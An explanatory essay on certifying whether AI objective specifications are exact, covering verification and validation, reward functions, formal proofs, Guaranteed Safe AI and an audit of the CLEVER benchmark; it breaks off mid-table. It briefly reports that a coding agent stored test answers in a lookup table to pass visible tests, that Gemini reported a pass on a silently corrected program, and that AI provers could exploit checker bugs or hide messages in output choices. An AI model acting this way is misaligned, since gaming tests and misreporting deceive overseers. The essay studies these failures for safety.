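# Can a formal specification of an AI's objective be certified as exact? What proofs, tests and human judgement can establish

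## What it would mean for an objective to be exact

People who build an AI system have to tell it what to achieve, often in a formal language that a machine can check or compute with. They may write a rule that gives each outcome a score, a logical condition that every output must satisfy, or a fixed set of tests that the system must pass. Any such formal statement of the objective is a *specification*. The builders' *intent* is what they want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The finished system may match the specification, the intent, both or neither.

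Code can meet its specification exactly and still not do what the user wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. One user may want to keep one copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Another may want to drop every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Each wish has its own precise specification, and a programmer can write correct code for either. If the code keeps one copy and the user wanted the repeated numbers gone, the error is in the specification.

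In 2018, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew the same division for AI systems but called its parts the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour"), as Analytics India Magazine reported.

### Two gaps

Engineers have names for closing the two gaps between a system, its specification and the intent behind it. *Verification* shows that the system meets its specification, and *validation* shows that the specification matches the intent. *Product Verification*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, describes verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements, while the customer cares whether the product will do what they intended. The next chapter, *Product Validation*, summarizes the contrast as whether "the product was done right" and whether "the right product was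 done". It also treats passing verification but failing validation as a familiar way for a project to go wrong, leading to redesign, negotiation with the customer or cancellation.

"Validation" has two meanings, though. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in slides for a systems engineering symposium, separated validating the requirements (do they represent what the customer needs?) from validating the product (does it satisfy the customer when representative people operate it in a representative setting?). Whether an objective is exact is a question about the requirements. A product can fail validation because of a bad specification or a bad implementation, and the failure alone does not show which.

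Metrologists, who study measurement, include this dependence in their definitions. Their joint committee, the JCGM, defines validation in *2.45 validation* as verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use", and notes in *2.44 verification* that not every verification is a validation. Something other than verification therefore has to establish that the requirements are adequate.

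Lahiri sorts verification tools by what they cover. Tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover each execution as it happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs. All three check a program only against its specification. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) points out that even a proof, the strongest of the three, does not establish whether the specification captures what its author meant. Whether an objective is exact depends on this gap between specification and intent, which is harder to close than the gap between program and specification.

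For ordinary programs, *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct specification as one that admits exactly the pairs of input and output that the user would accept. An incorrect specification may be too loose, admitting pairs the user would reject, or too strict, excluding pairs the user would accept, or both at once.

In one of their examples, the task is to return the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They had a language model, Qwen3.6-Flash, write a formal specification of this task thirty times. Five were correct. The most common result, which appeared eight times, allowed the right answer but also allowed −1 for every list. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1 (counting positions from 0), but a program that returned −1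 would also have passed this loose specification. Dai and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it is not too loose and "complete" if it is not too strict. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.

The definition is clear, but nobody can run it as a test. Dai and colleagues observe that only the user knows what is in the intended set, so a solver can compare a formula with another formula but not with that set.

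### Rewards, policies and a household robot

A system that acts over time needs a richer kind of objective than a set of acceptable outputs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do, usually write the objective as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step. The reward function is part of a *Markov decision process*, which also includes a set of states (where a robot stands, which rooms are dirty, which vases are intact), a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, the probabilities of each starting state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current step, not on earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each state.

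Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the total discounted reward of one run:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the total. The same policy can produce different totals on different runs because of chance. The *value* of a policy from a given state is the average total it produces starting there, and a policy is best if no other policy has a higher value.

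Consider a household robot that earns 1 for each room it cleans and loses b for each vase it breaks. Over a single day, with γ so close to 1 that discounting makes no difference, an outcome is worth (rooms cleaned) − b × (vases broken). For the robot's owner, b = 3, so a broken vase cancels out three clean rooms. This example is unrealistically easy, because the intent is a short formula and a specification can get only one number wrong. Suppose the robot has three plans for the day.

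| Plan | Rooms cleaned | Vases broken | Worth at b = 3 | Whole reward doubled | Worth at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Hasty | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Doubling the owner's whole reward doubles every entry, so slow still beats careful, careful still beats hasty, and no decision changes. More generally, multiplying a reward function by any positive number multiplies the expected total of every run by that number, so the best policies stay the same (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020).

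Changing b to 1, however, puts hasty ahead of careful. On a day too short for the slow plan, the owner wants four clean rooms and all her vases, but a robot with b = 1 breaks a vase.

### Four senses of "exact"

Read literally, "exact" means that the specification and the intent are the same function. This standard is too strict to be useful, because the doubled reward fails it even though no owner could tell the difference from the robot's choices. Requiring only that the numbers be close is not a good alternative. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function shrunk almost to zero and the negative of that function can be arbitrarily close numerically, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. For example, a robot that maximized minus one thousandth of the owner's reward would try to break vases, even though its reward for each vase would be only slightly different from that of a faithful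 robot that maximized plus one thousandth.

On a better reading, an objective is exact if it ranks all policies in the same order as the intended objective. The doubled reward meets this standard, but b = 1 does not because it swaps the careful and hasty policies.

A weaker reading requires only the same best policies. Here b = 1 passes, so long as the slow plan is available, since slow comes first under both rewards. Skalse and Abate note that rewards with the same ranking must share their best policies, but the converse does not hold. (Both relations are relative to a particular environment, and a full theory characterises exactly which changes to a reward preserve them.) *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows what the weaker reading leaves out, using a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines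 the best behaviour, but not whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. This omission may do no harm if a system always finds the best policy in a known environment. But real systems often settle for less than the best, or lose an option they once had, and then the order of the remaining policies matters.

Two reward functions can also share a best policy even though one permits behaviour that the other rules out. If a reward function is zero everywhere, every policy is a best policy under it, including the owner's favourite and one that smashes every vase. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a robot that maximises its own reward as exactly aligned with a person if *all* the policies that are best under the robot's reward are also best under the person's; the reverse need not hold.

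Some intents have no exact counterpart among Markov rewards. Abel and colleagues prove this for tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies and for tasks defined by an ordering of policies. In a household version of one of their cases, an owner wants her robot to either vacuum or mop each of two rooms. She doesn't care which it does, as long as it doesn't mop both. Suppose the robot's state keeps no record of what it did in the other room. If vacuuming both rooms, mopping only the first and mopping only the second are all to be best policies, then vacuuming and mopping must be equally good in each room, so mopping both is also a best policy. A small penalty for each mopping would rank mopping both last, but it would also make the robot prefer vacuuming, when the owner has no preference. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simpler example, the task "always go in the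 same direction", which fails for the same reason, because any policy that mixes the actions of two best policies is itself a best policy. In such cases we know before any testing that zero error is impossible, at least until someone adds the missing history to the state.

Finally, a specification can be exact because people stipulate that it is. The rules of chess, for example, define checkmate rather than approximate some deeper notion of it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) make such a stipulation to measure how far coding agents (AI systems that write software on their own) stray from what their users want. They give each agent a visible set of tests, hold back another set, and define the true objective as the share of held-back tests that the program passes. That definition cannot be wrong within the experiment, but they distinguish it from the users' intent and state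 that the held-back tests are finite and cannot certify that a program meets its full description.

The robot's owner could do the same and declare that what she wants is exactly the number of rooms cleaned minus three times the number of vases broken. This closes the validation gap only for as long as she accepts the results. If the robot breaks her grandmother's vase to clean four rooms, she may find that the formula was never quite what she meant, or that she hadn't decided how heirlooms should count until one broke.

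### Nearly exact

If requiring an exact match is too strict, we can allow a tolerance. Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, it loses at most ε of value compared with the best policy available, as measured by the person's own reward function. This means that V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s, where V\* is the value of the best policy and V is the value of the robot's, and exact alignment is the case ε = 0.

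On the short day, the robot with b = 1 chooses the hasty plan, worth 3 to the owner, over the careful plan, worth 4. This loss of 1 is within a tolerance of 1 but exceeds a tolerance of one half. The loss must be within the tolerance ε from every state, so a robot that behaves perfectly in the rooms it usually visits but badly in a cellar it enters once a year qualifies only if the loss in the cellar is also within ε. The loss depends on the house as well as on the error in b, because a robot with the same error can break more vases in a house that has more of them.

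Brown and colleagues also allow a test to pass a policy that exceeds the tolerance ε, provided the probability of this stays below a stated limit. A certificate may allow a tolerance of ε in the policy, a chance of error in the test, or both.

Neither concession removes the need for a target. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) compares AI with medical devices and aircraft controls, which engineers approve by measuring the deviation from a defined target and checking it against a justified threshold. Without a target there is no deviation to measure, so Agarwal calls the statement that a system is "99% aligned" vacuous. Agarwal also makes the much stronger claim that human values cannot supply such a target. That claim doesn't apply to the robot's owner, because the example stipulates her b = 3. The weaker claim, that certification needs a target, is hard to dispute,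 because the ε in the definition is an amount of *intended* value, and whoever certifies it must already know something about the intent.

### The next case

Suppose the owner cannot look inside the robot and wants to know whether its b is 3. She watches it refuse to break one vase to clean two extra rooms, then break one vase to clean four extra rooms. She would make the same choices, but so would a robot with any b between 2 and 4. If the robot's b is in fact 2.2, it will next break two vases to clean five extra rooms, which gains 0.6 under its reward function and loses 1 under hers.

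She can add that trade to her list, and a robot that passes it must have a b between 2.5 and 4. Further trades narrow the range, but it always includes values other than 3. A trade of exactly three rooms for one vase does not help, because she is indifferent and either choice passes. In a small house, the remaining values may all lead to the same decisions as 3, in which case the difference does not matter.

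All of this assumes that the robot's rule has the right form. Without that assumption, more rules would fit the same tests. The robot might assign a penalty of 3 for a vase in every room she has tested and no penalty for a vase in the attic. In Lahiri's example, a user could check a thousand lists in which no number repeats, and both readings of "remove duplicates" would pass every check.

Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case when they asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a compiler for the programming language C. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program then recognised each test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of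 the held-back ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests. If the visible tests are the specification, the table nearly met it.

The number of rival rules that fit a finite list depends on which rules were candidates to begin with. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that agree on all of them but differ in how well aligned they are, and calls this a modelling assumption, not a theorem. It is reasonable for large neural networks, which are flexible enough to behave differently on a few inputs and identically on the rest. But it can be false for the robot. If the owner knows that the robot's rule is rooms minus b times vases, and that b is a whole number, then b must be 3 if the robot refuses five rooms for two vases and accepts seven rooms for two vases.

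## What a formal proof certifies

To produce a formal proof, engineers write the specification in a language precise enough for a computer to process. They then write a *model* of the system in the same language, describing what each program instruction does and, for a robot, the house it moves about in. A person or a machine writes the *proof*, a chain of steps leading from the model to the statement that the specification holds in every case. A small program called the *proof checker* accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Anyone can run the checker again, so an accepted proof is a *certificate*, a checkable record that guarantees a stated property under stated assumptions.

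Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about half a working day per line of code (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Kleppmann expects AI to remove most of this work, because nobody needs to trust the author of a proof. If a language model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

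Suppose the owner of the household robot wants a proof that it never hits a vase. The model contains a floor plan, the positions of the vases, the robot's width and its stopping distance. A valid proof covers every route the robot could take, including the yearly trip to the cellar that nobody tested. But if the model assumes every vase stays on its shelf, the theorem will still be true even if the cat pushes a vase into the hallway and the robot runs it over.

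*The very idea of program verification* (McCarthy, 1989) lists ways a verified program can still fail. The machine may break down, the manual may misdescribe the machine, or there may be an error in the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions. The proof checker may also be faulty, or the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. Engineers can check a compiler or chip against its own specification, but they can check a specification only against the intent behind it.

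### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts whole numbers, and she writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". If f(x) stands for the output on input x, this says:

for every input x and every position i except the last, f(x)[i] ≤ f(x)[i+1]

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only that neighbouring numbers in the output be in order. The proof is that an empty list has no neighbouring numbers, so none can be out of order. The checker correctly accepts this proof, and it would also accept a proof for a program that always returns 1, 2, 3.

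The user repairs the specification by adding "and is a rearrangement of the input", meaning that every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. The empty list now fails for the input 3, 1, 2. If she had required only that the same numbers occur in both lists, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both conditions, each input has exactly one acceptable output, because the smallest number has to come first, then the next smallest, and so on. The specification is therefore exact for a user who wants her numbers sorted.

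The proof about the empty list could not reveal the omission. A reader might have wondered why the proof never uses the input, but that suspicion would come from knowing what people sort lists for, and a proof checker has no information about that.

Even the repaired specification suits only some users. A program that sorts people by age can put two forty-year-olds in either order, so a user who wants ties to keep their original order needs another condition. Some proof methods also show only that if the program finishes, its answer is right, so a program that runs forever counts as a correct sorting program. McCarthy notes that engineers using these methods must prove separately that the program stops.

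A proof can also be about the wrong program. To prove something about code in an ordinary language such as Python, engineers usually translate the code into the proof tool's language, and the translation may omit a bug in the original. Testing has the same problem. When verification engineers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test, Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported a pass.

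### Trusting the checker

Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past a proof checker, because the checker is a small program that people have verified. This is a fair description of the core of a good proof tool, but less so of everything around it.

A proof can be misleading if it adds an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. An AI system that cannot prove a difficult step may assume it as an axiom, and the checker will then accept whatever follows from it. Even a widely accepted axiom can limit what a proof is useful for. The axiom of choice, for example, allows a proof that an answer exists without giving any way to compute it, so the proof doesn't help someone who needs a program that finds the answer.

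Convenience features in proof tools can also let users prove false or misleading theorems. ACL2, a proof tool for programs in the language Lisp, has a command that makes users responsible for soundness, and after using it they can get ACL2 to accept that 1 + 1 = 3. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a file can run arbitrary code while it is being compiled, and it can redefine notation so that a familiar-looking theorem means something else.

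Checkers also have *soundness bugs*, errors that let through a proof of something false. A single one casts doubt on every certificate from that checker, because in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The developers of Agda, another proof tool, collect such bugs under the label "false". In 2026 their list had 9 open and 74 closed entries.

A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on an obscure bug of this kind and would gain little by exploiting it. An AI system in training, however, may earn a reward for every proof that the checker accepts. That reward could lead it to exploit the bug, much as the coding agent stored the answers to its tests in a table.

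One defence is a Lean command that lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. A newer tool, Comparator, guards against deliberate cheating. It takes the theorem's statement from a file that a person trusts, compiles the untrusted proof in isolation, and checks that the proof establishes that statement from permitted axioms only. Running a second, independently written checker also helps, because a false proof would pass only if both checkers had bugs that let it through. These precautions can make the checker the least worrying assumption on McCarthy's list, but they cannot help with a bad specification. For example, Comparator would accept a proof that the output of the empty-list program is always in ascending order.

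### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of what a computer will do is "not even a theoretical possibility". He claimed that the phrase "program verification" hides an ambiguity between algorithms and programs running on machines. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a running program is a physical cause, so people can know its effects only from experience, which never gives certainty.

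His main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that one can in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by pure deduction. (Hoare had added "in any given environment", as the mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out, and the debate turns largely on whether that environment is a physical machine or a mathematical description of one.)

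Ten verification researchers sent the journal an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man, since researchers in the field had carefully stated the limits of their proofs. They added that verification already extended to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that these too are physical things once they run, so the same limit applies. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people who pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

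Much later, Ladkin (2019) replied in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, with the example of a specification that is true whatever happens. Every real program on every real machine provably meets it, so some proofs about physical machines are possible. This refutes the most sweeping version of Fetzer's claim, but the guarantee is absolute only because the specification allows the machine to do anything.

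The logician Jon Barwise gave what seems to me the most useful answer,

 which concedes something to both sides. A theorem about a program, as Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, explained in 1989, is a theorem about a mathematical model, and it carries over to the machine as far as the model fits. Usually nobody can prove the fit. But this is true of all applied mathematics, and computers are an easy case, because we understand well how they work.

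Barwise was more worried about a computer's users and surroundings. He observed that many bugs come from situations nobody anticipated rather than from programming errors, and that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user.

McCarthy illustrated this difference with a program that directs landings at an airport. One specification requires the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. This concerns the program's inputs and outputs, so a proof needs only the program's text and the rules of the programming language. Another specification requires the aircraft to land safely. To prove that, engineers must also assume that the sensors and radio work, that pilots obey, and that no aircraft are flying outside the system. Many of the objectives people want to give AI systems also concern events outside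 the program. For example, the robot's owner cares about what happens to her vases, not which commands the robot sends to its wheels.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for proving things about outcomes, a family of approaches called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A *world model* describes what would happen as a result of each output of the AI system, and should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

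Each component comes in grades of strength:

| Component | Weaker grades | Middle grades | Strongest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator trained on data | Models of cause and effect that a machine has learned and people have tested, or that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics; or no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
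| Safety specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties; logical rules with learned components for human concepts; AI-written parts that people have audited | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; at the very top, everything humans might want in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or sets of tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever | A known limit on what a finite search has missed; a proved limit on the probability of failure; a proof short enough for people to read |

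Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above. The grades rank approaches by how much safety they would provide *if they succeeded*, so a high grade for a hand-written specification does not measure how likely its author was to leave out a clause.

Unlike most reward functions, a safety specification must be something a system can satisfy completely. A system can completely satisfy "break no vases today" but not "clean as many rooms as possible, without limit." Once a system has satisfied the specification, it gains nothing by optimizing further.

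The specification can also be deliberately too strict. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A proof of safety therefore doesn't need an exact specification. The specification can exclude some acceptable behaviour as long as it excludes all unacceptable behaviour. This is easier to achieve than exactness, but people still have to judge whether a specification achieves it.

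Uncertainty about the world model lowers the probability that a proven guarantee holds in reality. Suppose a system is proved to meet its specification for n steps within the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000 steps. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world.

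### The critics and the replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, responds in detail to two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's central objection, which is close to Fetzer's, is that the guarantees apply to a simplified model and not to the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars with formally verified software. The guarantee covered the program's internal design, but it did not ensure a safe landing or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly objects that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer that researchers spend their time asking directly what could go wrong.

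The co-author replies that a model can be true without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct at 20 degrees and at 49. Similarly, the robot's model could allow a vase to stand anywhere on the floor, and the proof would then have to show that the robot stops for any object in its path. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, a requirement Dickson had called a further obstacle. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system if they differ.

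This answers the charge of imprecision well, but it is weaker against the charge of omission. Someone still has to know that the temperature cannot reach 51, and a monitor detects only what its designers thought to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right that explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but those assumptions can still be false.

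Dickson also accuses the proposal's supporters of promising failure rates of zero when only estimates are available. The co-author calls this a false choice, because a proof can also set a limit on the probability of failure, such as "there is at most a 1% chance that this component exceeds 15°C". Dickson objects too that guarantees may hold only for short periods. The co-author responds with a design that has two controllers. A verifier tries to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the advanced controller will stay within reach of a safe state. If the verifier can't prove this, a simpler controller takes over, so the long-term guarantee depends on the simpler controller.

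The sharpest disagreement is about DNA. Both critics doubt that anyone could prove a synthetic sequence harmless, and Hatfield-Dodds said it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The co-author proposes a narrower check, which models whether each protein encoded by a virus's genes could help the virus through the outer membrane of a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. The co-author admits that this deliberately strict specification would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It is also narrower than Dalrymple and colleagues' specification for DNA screening, which covers toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, because a toxin can harm people without infecting them.

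Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even neural networks with only a few billion parameters are far too large to verify. The proposal does not depend on verifying them, because the verifier can check each output even if the network that produced it remains unexplained.

A clever system might also hide harmful information in its choice among acceptable outputs. The co-author's remedy is to prove that only one output is acceptable, so that the system can only give that output or decline to answer. The repaired sorting specification allows only one output for a list of whole numbers. But when people are sorted by age, those of the same age can appear in any order, and a system could use that order to encode a message.

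Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one the proof covers. The co-author suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

One objection is that formal specifications will never capture what people mean by safety. The co-author replies that Guaranteed Safe AI specifies only which states a system may not enter in a particular setting, such as a power grid, rather than human preferences as a whole. It is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. AI tools can help find gaps in a specification, and many people can inspect the result, but the co-author grants that this does not close the gap between specification and intent.

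### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' actions and provide guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. Nora Ammann has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who is now technical advisor.

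The plan has also changed. In May 2026, Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof, and now focuses on cybersecurity. It also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one reason was that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available.

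Hatfield-Dodds had also argued that safe, restricted tools would lose out to more general systems, and that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. A gatekeeper protects only against systems whose operators use it. The change of plan supports his doubt that people would confine powerful AI to verified channels, though it does not show that the proofs would have failed.

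Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. Her programme therefore funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. For the sorting program, showing the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty list as the output would have been enough to reveal the problem.

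## Checking a specification against what was meant

A proof checker cannot detect that a specification leaves something out, so people have to compare the specification with the intent. They can read it, try it on cases whose answers they know, test it on random inputs, translate it back into ordinary language, or have someone write a second specification and prove the two equivalent.

There is little theory about how well any of this works. In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods spent a week on the problem at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. The organisers, Chechik, Kang and colleagues, observed in *Specification Engineering* that researchers know little about what makes a specification correct or how to validate one against a user's intent. The participants did not even agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description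 of how a program should behave, while others counted nearly everything programmers produce, including the code. They decided it was more useful to discuss properties of specifications, such as whether people can read, analyse and change them.

There is better evidence about one particular set of specifications, because researchers have tried several of these methods on it.

### Two faulty specifications

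*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 161 small programming tasks that test whether AI systems can write programs along with proofs in Lean. Most tasks ask for one short function, such as one that adds two numbers or removes the vowels from a text. Each task has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. The AI system writes its own specification from the description and tries to prove it equivalent to the reference. Then it writes a program and tries to prove that the program meets the reference.

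Thakur and colleagues wanted their benchmark, CLEVER, to have better specifications than FVAPPS, an earlier benchmark whose specifications a language model had written. One FVAPPS task asks for the least money a candidate must spend to win every vote, given that some voters will follow others for free. Its specification requires only a few simple properties, such as that the answer is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 meets it. People therefore wrote every CLEVER specification by hand, taking 25 minutes over each on average and another 15 to review one another's work.

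The published dataset, *CLEVER*, includes a task that gives the length a of a triangle's side and the height h and asks for the area (entry 45). With "→" for "implies" and "∧" for "and", the reference specification is:

a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h)

Its author evidently meant two separate rules: if the side is zero, the area is zero; otherwise, twice the area divided by the side equals the height. But Lean groups "∧" more tightly than "→", so everything after the first arrow applies only when a = 0. For a triangle with side 5 and height 3, the area is 7.5, but this specification also accepts 0 or minus a million. Brackets around "a = 0 → result = 0" would fix it.

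Entry 49 asks for the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by p, where n and p are whole numbers that cannot be negative. The reference is:

0 < p ∧ result < p ∧ (p × k + result = 2ⁿ for some whole number k)

The specification is exact for every p above zero. With n = 3 and p = 5, for example, 8 = 5 × 1 + 3, so the only result it allows is 3. But it has to hold for all inputs, including p = 0, where "0 < p" is false whatever the result. This means no program can meet the specification, even one that gives the right remainder whenever there is one. The condition should have been "*if* 0 < p, then…" instead of "0 < p *and*…".

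The triangle specification is too loose and the remainder specification is too strict, and both had passed review by a second person.

### Reading, examples and random tests

Reading is the most direct method, because a reader who knows what the user wants can in principle notice any kind of fault. In practice, readers see what they expect. Thakur and colleagues print one of their faulty specifications in the paper itself, as an example of good practice. The task (entry 72) is to return "true" exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. An obvious specification says that the result is true if and only if both conditions hold. Thakur and colleagues rejected it because an AI system could copy it straight into the program. Their replacement has four clauses:

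- if the result is true, the list reads the same in both directions;
- if the result is true, the sum is at most w;
- if the list does not read the same in both directions, the result is false;
- if the sum is more than w, the result is false.

The last two clauses only restate the first two. None of the four ever requires the result to be true, so a program that always answers "false" meets them all. A reader who sees two clauses about each condition can easily assume they cover both directions.

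Testing the specification on known cases depends less on attention, but the choice of cases matters. The dataset lists 7.5 as the right answer for the triangle with side 5 and height 3, and the faulty specification accepts 7.5. To expose the fault, someone has to test a wrong answer and see that the specification accepts that too, but collections of examples usually contain only right answers. For the remainder task, someone would have to try p = 0, which people tend to leave out because the question makes no sense there.

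The known cases may also be wrong. One column of the dataset lists the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 as 4,950, and another lists the correct sum, 5,050. The vowel-removal task has test cases copied from a different task, in which "cat" should become "catac".

Random property-based testing generates thousands of inputs instead of using hand-picked cases, and checks whether a stated property holds for each. To test a specification this way, an engineer can check that it accepts the outputs of a program she trusts, then alter those outputs and check that it rejects them. This would expose the triangle fault almost at once, and the remainder fault as soon as the generator produced p = 0.

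The error in entry 72 is harder to catch with random tests, because the specification goes wrong only on lists that read the same in both directions, and only about one in 100,000 random lists of ten digits does. Whoever writes the test generator can make it produce such lists, but only if she thinks of them. She also needs a trusted program, which may not exist, and a specification that a computer can evaluate. Thakur and colleagues deliberately wrote the CLEVER specifications in a form that a computer cannot simply run, so that AI systems could not copy the answer. That probably helps explain why one team using property-based testing flagged only 18 of the 161 specifications, nearly all for being too loose.

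### Translating back

A person or a language model can also translate a specification back into ordinary language. The translator should see only the formula, not the original request, and the user then compares the translation with what she asked for. This helps users who cannot read Lean, and it is good at exposing specifications that clearly state the wrong requirement. For example, one CLEVER reference (entry 94) describes the smallest prime in a list when the task is to find the largest, and anyone could spot that error in a plain translation.

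Translating the formula into English is less reliable for the triangle. A careless translator would write "if the side is zero the area is zero, and if it isn't, twice the area divided by the side is the height". This is what the author meant, but the formula means something different. English has no brackets to show how the clauses are grouped, so the translation hides the mistake. A careful translator would have to write something like "when the side is zero, the area must be zero; otherwise any answer is allowed."

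Translating a formula back into ordinary language can also bring back the ambiguity that the formula had removed. The two specifications of "remove duplicates" discussed earlier, one keeping a single copy of each repeated number and the other dropping every copy, could both be translated as "removes duplicates", and the user would approve whichever one she was shown.

### A second specification: the audit of CLEVER

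The last method is to have someone else write a second specification from the same description and then prove that the two are equivalent. If the proof fails, they differ somewhere, and the search for a proof often turns up an input on which they differ. CLEVER uses this method to grade AI systems, on the assumption that its reference specifications are correct.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, dropped that assumption. They gave all 161 tasks to three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent could not prove its specification equivalent to the reference, it had to report that it had simply failed, that one of the specifications contradicted the description, or that both were defensible readings. It had to support either of the last two verdicts with an argument or a counterexample. Sosso and colleagues based their final verdicts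 on Claude's runs, whose outputs they inspected.

They judged 80 of the 161 references wrong. Another entry relied on a faulty helper function. In 13 more, the reference was sound but the description allowed a different valid reading. In 65, Claude wrote a specification and proved it equivalent to a sound reference, and in the remaining 2 it produced no valid specification. Thakur and colleagues reviewed each finding, accepted them all and are correcting the benchmark.

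At least one of the other two agents, whose results were not used to reach those verdicts, attributed the fault to the reference in 77 of the 81 faulty entries. Together with the acceptance by the benchmark's authors, this makes it very unlikely that the faults are false reports from one model. The count is better read as a minimum, since a fault also present in Claude's specification would have gone unnoticed.

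Sosso and colleagues sorted the faults by cause. Five references have two kinds of fault, so the numbers add up to 85.

| Kind of fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
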